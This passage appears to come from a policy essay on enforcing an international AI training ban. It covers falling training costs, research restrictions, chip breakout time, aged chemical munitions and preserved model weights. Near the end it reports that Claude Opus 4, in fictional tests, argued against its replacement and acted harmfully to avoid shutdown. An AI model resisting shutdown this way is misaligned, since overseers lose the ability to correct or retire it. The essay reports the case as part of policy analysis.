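If the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, as it did for GPT-2, the $100 million model would still cost about $1 million after five years. A factor of 16 would bring it down to $95, which is hard to believe. At current rental prices, $95 buys only about twice the computing that *nanochat* uses to match GPT-2, whose conversation the documentation compares to a kindergartener's. The factor of 16 was measured over two years of rapid catching up, and it can't simply continue until training is almost free.

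A ban would also change the rate of progress. If companies stopped increasing the size of their training runs, they would lose the gains that come from scale. But Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems that do AI research could speed progress up. They estimate that better hardware adds another factor of 1.3 a year. Combined with the factor of 3, that would reduce the five-year cost from $410,000 to about $111,000, unless the ban also stopped chips from improving.

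These figures cover only the computing for a successful run. A rebuilder without the logs would also have to pay for failed attempts, staff and data. A government could reasonably use the formula to plan for the next year or two, but it should measure the rate again before relying on a longer forecast.

### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research because better methods could let people build dangerous models with the hardware their proposed treaty allows. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell threefold each year, governments would have to lower the limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips to five after one year, and to less than one after three, to keep the same level of protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

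Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer reduced the computing needed to train a model by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could prepare for a steady threefold fall each year but might get no warning of a sudden one. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing that monitoring chips would no longer help.

The treaty would therefore cover research into more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to monitor. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The proposal cites a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, and the US Atomic Energy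 Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons design secret by default.

The American precedent for making research secret by default is legally uncertain. The government went to court in 1979 to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech. Secrecy would be harder to defend for AI research, because much of it is already public and most has ordinary uses.

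Deciding which research is dangerous would also be difficult. Muon, a training method that began in the contest METR studied, was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The contest uses eight chips, half the number the treaty would leave unmonitored. A rule that covered work like Muon would therefore have to cover hobbyists too.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, identifies further weaknesses, although he also works at MIRI and helped write the treaty. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state might keep inspectors out of its classified programmes even if it had nothing to hide. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing people would achieve much less. Barnett still thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and he rates progress in training methods as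 almost impossible to reverse.

If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that progress depends on scale, limiting large training runs would slow the fall in costs, and governments could restrict research more narrowly. These measures would not protect them from another advance as large as the transformer. There is a strong case for some research restrictions if a ban is meant to last decades, but nobody has shown that inspectors could enforce them.

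### Leaving the chips in place

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that letting countries keep their AI chips makes breakout time too short. They write that if governments scrapped the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

A state that still had its chips might be able to rebuild a destroyed model in days. If it expelled inspectors from a data centre with 10,000 H100s, and each chip managed a thousand trillion useful operations a second, it could run the 4 × 10^24 operations needed to train DeepSeek-R1 in under five days. A model that costs $100 million to train, at $3 an hour per chip, needs about 33 million chip-hours, which is 139 days on 10,000 chips or two weeks on 100,000. The state would need the code and data ready, but it could prepare those without using many chips.

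The treaty is meant to lengthen the time needed to rebuild a model without scrapping anything. It would let its governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year and require equipment for switching chips off remotely. It would also control sales of chipmaking machines more strictly than chip sales, because a factory can produce chips for many years. Remote switches might not stop a state that had physical control of the chips and time to tamper with them.

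Scrapping the chips would end most large AI services, including harmless ones. It would also give countries less reason to join the agreement, since members could otherwise keep using their hardware. Scher and colleagues do not think the longer breakout time is clearly worth these drawbacks. Their judgement depends on other governments being willing to act within days or weeks of a violation. Scrapping the chips would give those governments more time, but the extra time would shrink each year that research continued, because a state would need fewer new chips to rebuild the same model.

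## Ageing munitions and outdated models

Time affects both a hidden stock of weapons and a state's ability to rebuild one. Chemical agents break down and leak, so shells that inspectors miss usually become less useful to an army each year. Model weights last as long as somebody keeps copying them, though newer models may make them less valuable.

### Old shells in Iraq

During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq could not make chemical weapons good enough to keep in reserve, according to the United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006). Its main factory filled munitions to order, and the army used most of them during the war. Leaking and defective munitions went back to the factory, where hundreds piled up, according to *Past storage, handling and deployment of chemical and biological munitions by Iraq* (2004), a report by UNMOVIC, the UN body whose inspectors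 left Iraq just before the 2003 invasion.

Iraq's nerve agents degraded with age. In June 2004, an Iraqi source gave Polish troops two old sarin rockets from a depot that American forces had partly blown up in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group found that the rockets had leaked and the remaining agent had partly decomposed, and judged that they would have "limited, if any, impact" if insurgents fired them. Of 17 more rockets from the same depot, only four were intact enough to test, and their agent also seemed to have degraded.

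Mustard agent lasted much longer. In February 2003, UN inspectors drilled into ten mustard shells left over from before 1991, and a laboratory found that the contents were still highly pure, according to UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004). The United States was still destroying mustard shells in 2023, more than 50 years after it stopped making them.

By June 2006, coalition forces in Iraq had recovered about 500 munitions containing mustard or sarin. Senator Rick Santorum announced that they had found Iraq's stockpiles, but intelligence officials told CBS News that the weapons predated 1991 and had degraded too far to work as designed. Such shells can still injure anyone who opens them.

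### Less useful to fire, more dangerous to handle

In 1991, Iraq buried more than 1,000 chemical rockets that coalition attacks had damaged or destroyed. The next year, workers dug up about 800 of them under UN supervision. The rockets could no longer be fired, but many still contained viable agent, and UNMOVIC reports that inspectors kept finding contaminated munitions at the site until 1998.

The American M55 rocket caused similar trouble over a much longer period. The Army made about 300,000 of them between 1961 and 1966, according to Time. Sarin tended to corrode the rocket's aluminium casing and leak. The leaked agent could speed up the decay of the propellant, which might ignite by itself.

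According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the Army declared the M55 rocket obsolete and of no military value in 1982, and declared it hazardous waste in 1984. In 1985, Congress ordered the Army to destroy the rockets because they might self-ignite.

In December 1994, GAO questioned the Army's assurance that it could store the stockpile safely until 2004. The Army had relied on old data and had not analysed leaking munitions. Its propellant samples came from one central store, although temperature and humidity varied between depots. GAO wanted an emergency plan for disposing of M55 rockets.

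A later, more reassuring Army study estimated that a leaking rocket sealed in an outer container would ignite at any given site only once in about 30,000 to 100,000 years. The National Academies considered this estimate reasonable.

Ageing caused more trouble at the destruction plants. In some rockets, the sarin had thickened into a gel, so the standard destruction method did not work. These rockets took about 30 times as long to destroy as those with liquid agent, according to American City & County's *U.S. Army Urged To Accelerate Chemical Weapons Destruction*. The National Academies found that degradation added very little to the overall risk, but it exposed workers to more danger and delayed disposal, which left people near the depots at risk for longer. The Academies recommended destroying the sarin munitions as soon as possible.

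Decay therefore gives a state a reason to destroy weapons it no longer values. It also makes hidden weapons less useful. If Iraq had hidden more sarin rockets like these in 1991, they would probably have been of little use to its army by 2004, even if inspectors had never found them.

### Keeping a file for 20 years

The drives that store model weights also wear out. Flash memory slowly loses its charge without power, and hard disks break down. But a holder can keep several copies of the weights, check their hashes from time to time, and use a good copy to replace a damaged one.

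Suppose each drive has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year. A single drive that nobody checks has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. If the holder keeps three drives and replaces any failures at the end of each year, the holder loses the model only if all three fail in the same year:

chance of losing the model within 20 years = 1 − (1 − 0.05^3)^20 = about 0.25%

A drive buried in a garden is hard to find, but its owner has to dig it up occasionally to copy the file or risk losing it. This gives inspectors a small advantage against the best-hidden copies. The advantage is small because copying takes only about an hour and requires no factory.

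### What people mean by an obsolete model

People may call a model obsolete because its file no longer runs on current machines, because a better model exists, or because defences against its abilities have improved. Only the first of these resembles the decay of a munition.

A programmer can usually make an unreadable model file usable by converting it to a current format or rewriting the software that loads it. Running the model consists mostly of multiplication and addition, which any computer can do. The programmer needs to know the model's design, so a thief who took only the weights might have more trouble. The designs of published models are public, and GPT-2, for example, still runs on current free software after seven years.

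An outdated model can still do everything it could do on the day of its release. Its holder loses only an advantage over other people. That loss matters to a company selling the model or a state that wants better hacking tools than its rivals, but it matters much less if the danger is that the model can explain how to make a weapon, because the explanation works just as well after a better model appears.

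Better defences can make an old ability less harmful. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself and that partner organisations were already using it to find and fix them. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A stolen model that could exploit only those flaws would be much less useful once everyone had installed the fixes.

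But users don't install fixes immediately, and attackers can study a published fix to learn where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM 5.3's hacking ability six to seven months behind that of the best closed models. A model that far behind can therefore still exploit flaws before users are protected.

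### How long a lead lasts

Without a ban, models fall behind quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of general ability for about a year after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and July 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

A thief, however, may care less about which model leads than about how soon anyone can download an equally good one. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. When they required the open model to score strictly higher than the leading model, the average gap grew to six months.

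The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include unreleased ones.

Later estimates vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an open model released in June was four to seven months behind at hacking, while earlier open models were six to ten months behind. The gap may be widening again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reported in November that tighter chip controls and stronger defences against distillation could leave Chinese developers, who make many of the open models, nine months behind.

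### A copy stolen today

Suppose a thief copied the best closed model on 3 December 2026 and no ban was in force. The dates below are based on the seven-week median, Epoch AI's four-month average and the upper end of Barry's estimate for hacking. The last row is based on Epoch AI's 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

| Date | What would probably have happened by then |
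|---|---|
| Late January 2027 | A newer model has taken the lead |
| Early April 2027 | Anyone can download a model with similar general ability |
| Early July 2027 | Anyone can download a model that is as good at hacking |
| December 2027 | A model with similar general ability runs on a home computer |

An unreleased model might keep its lead for longer, and developers of open models might take longer to match a sudden jump in ability. Still, stealing a model would probably give the thief an advantage of months rather than years. A state that wanted to stay ahead this way would have to steal a new model several times a year.

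### When progress stops

A ban on training better models would remove most of this time limit, because a hidden copy would keep its rank for as long as the ban held. Its rank could even rise, since a copy of the fifth-best model would become the best in the world once everyone had destroyed the top four.

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, and the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 152. Suppose a ban at that time had eliminated every model better than Kimi K2.6, except one hidden copy of GPT-5.5 Pro. Without the ban, developers of open models might have closed the gap in four to six months. If the ban stopped all progress, the gap would be just as large 20 years later.

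This is a serious problem for any ban meant to last decades, because it makes cheating more rewarding. A developer who keeps a copy today gets a few months' advantage, but under a ban that advantage could last a generation. Rival governments would know this and might trust each other less.

But the argument doesn't show that the world would be safer without a ban. Without one, a stolen copy loses its rank among models because equally good models spread to everyone. If the main danger is what one person could do with such a model, a single hidden copy is much less worrying than a model anyone can download. Rank matters mostly between rivals, such as two governments that each suspect the other of cheating.

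The value of a hidden copy also depends on what the ban leaves legal. MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep using existing models, so a hidden copy of one that is already available would give its holder no advantage. A stolen copy of an unreleased model would be a greater problem for the treaty.

A limit on training might not stop progress completely, either. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, 66 times the limit in MIRI's treaty. If better methods reduced the computing needed threefold each year, somebody could match GPT-5 within the limit after a little under four years, and a hidden copy of GPT-5 would then lose its advantage. Restricting research to prevent this would therefore also protect the advantage of anyone who had secretly kept a copy.

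Governments could reduce this advantage by continuing to improve defences during the ban. But if the hidden model were better than any legal one, it might find flaws that the defenders' tools had missed.

### Making old weights more capable

A hidden copy of a model may also become more capable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews ways to improve a finished model. A developer can give it tools such as a web browser, write better prompts, have it produce several answers and choose the best, or train it a little further.

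Davidson and colleagues compared these methods by estimating how much extra computing during the original training would have produced the same gain. Most of the methods they reviewed matched the gain from increasing that computing more than fivefold, and some matched an increase of more than 20-fold. Further training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run. They based these estimates on published results for the much weaker models of the time and did not run new experiments.

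DeepSeek's models are a more recent example. The company released V3 in December 2024, then trained its weights further to make R1 and, a year later, V3.2. V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142 and V3.2 scores 146. The 13-point gain from V3 to V3.2 is larger than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations and V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24, including the training it inherited from V3, so the improvement needed about 27 per cent more computing.

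Somebody working in secret would struggle to repeat this. The extra 9 × 10^23 operations would take about 21 months on the 16 chips that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, and training also needs more memory than running the model.

Improving the tools around a model takes far less hardware. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, points out that standard coding tests run models through a very simple program. Developers train their models to work with more elaborate programs, such as Claude Code. An old model might therefore perform better with good software than its test scores suggest. The holder could download that software or have a legal model help write it.

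Regulators therefore can't assume that a hidden model will be only as capable as it was when the ban began. To update their estimates, they could test the best legal models with each new set of tools and measure how much the tools improve performance. This would be safer than keeping a banned model to test, though the results might not apply exactly to hidden models.

### The old models that companies keep

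Armies have little reason to keep leaking rockets, but companies have several reasons to keep old models, even though they stop offering them quickly. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* cites an estimate that a model's time in service has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after user complaints made it reverse an earlier attempt. But a government can't infer that a company has deleted a model's weights because it no longer offers the model.

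In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a small, low-cost step that would let it make old models available again.

Anthropic's reasons for preserving the weights of retired models include research on past models and the wishes of users who prefer them. It also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. Another reason is safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when the testers gave it no other options, behaved harmfully to avoid being shut down.

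Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do this for every model. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed six other recently retired models that customers could no longer use. Under the 2025 commitment, Anthropic should still have the weights of all six.

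A ban that covered only models in service would miss this archive. The archive would be fairly easy to declare, since a company that deliberately preserves its models should know where the official copies are. But inspectors would have to deal with each model separately, and if the company were ordered to destroy the models, it would have to break its public promise to preserve them. A law could override that promise, although it would be better to settle the conflict when writing the law than after an order arrives.

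Some people may resist destroying model weights for moral reasons. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that it is disrespectful to retire models that object to being retired. Anyone who believes this would probably object even more strongly to erasing the weights. An employee with that view might save a copy without planning to sell or use it, so investigators could not rely on signs of payment or misuse to find it. Keeping the weights in encrypted custody instead might satisfy some of these critics.

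The preservation promise also has no clear end. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for others to take over. A company's failure would be dangerous for a government enforcing a ban, because the company's drives could pass to a buyer who did not know what was on them. The law could require the company to name a custodian in advance, or to destroy the archive before selling any equipment. The company should also keep its AI systems out of the erasure work, given how Claude Opus 4 behaved when it faced replacement.
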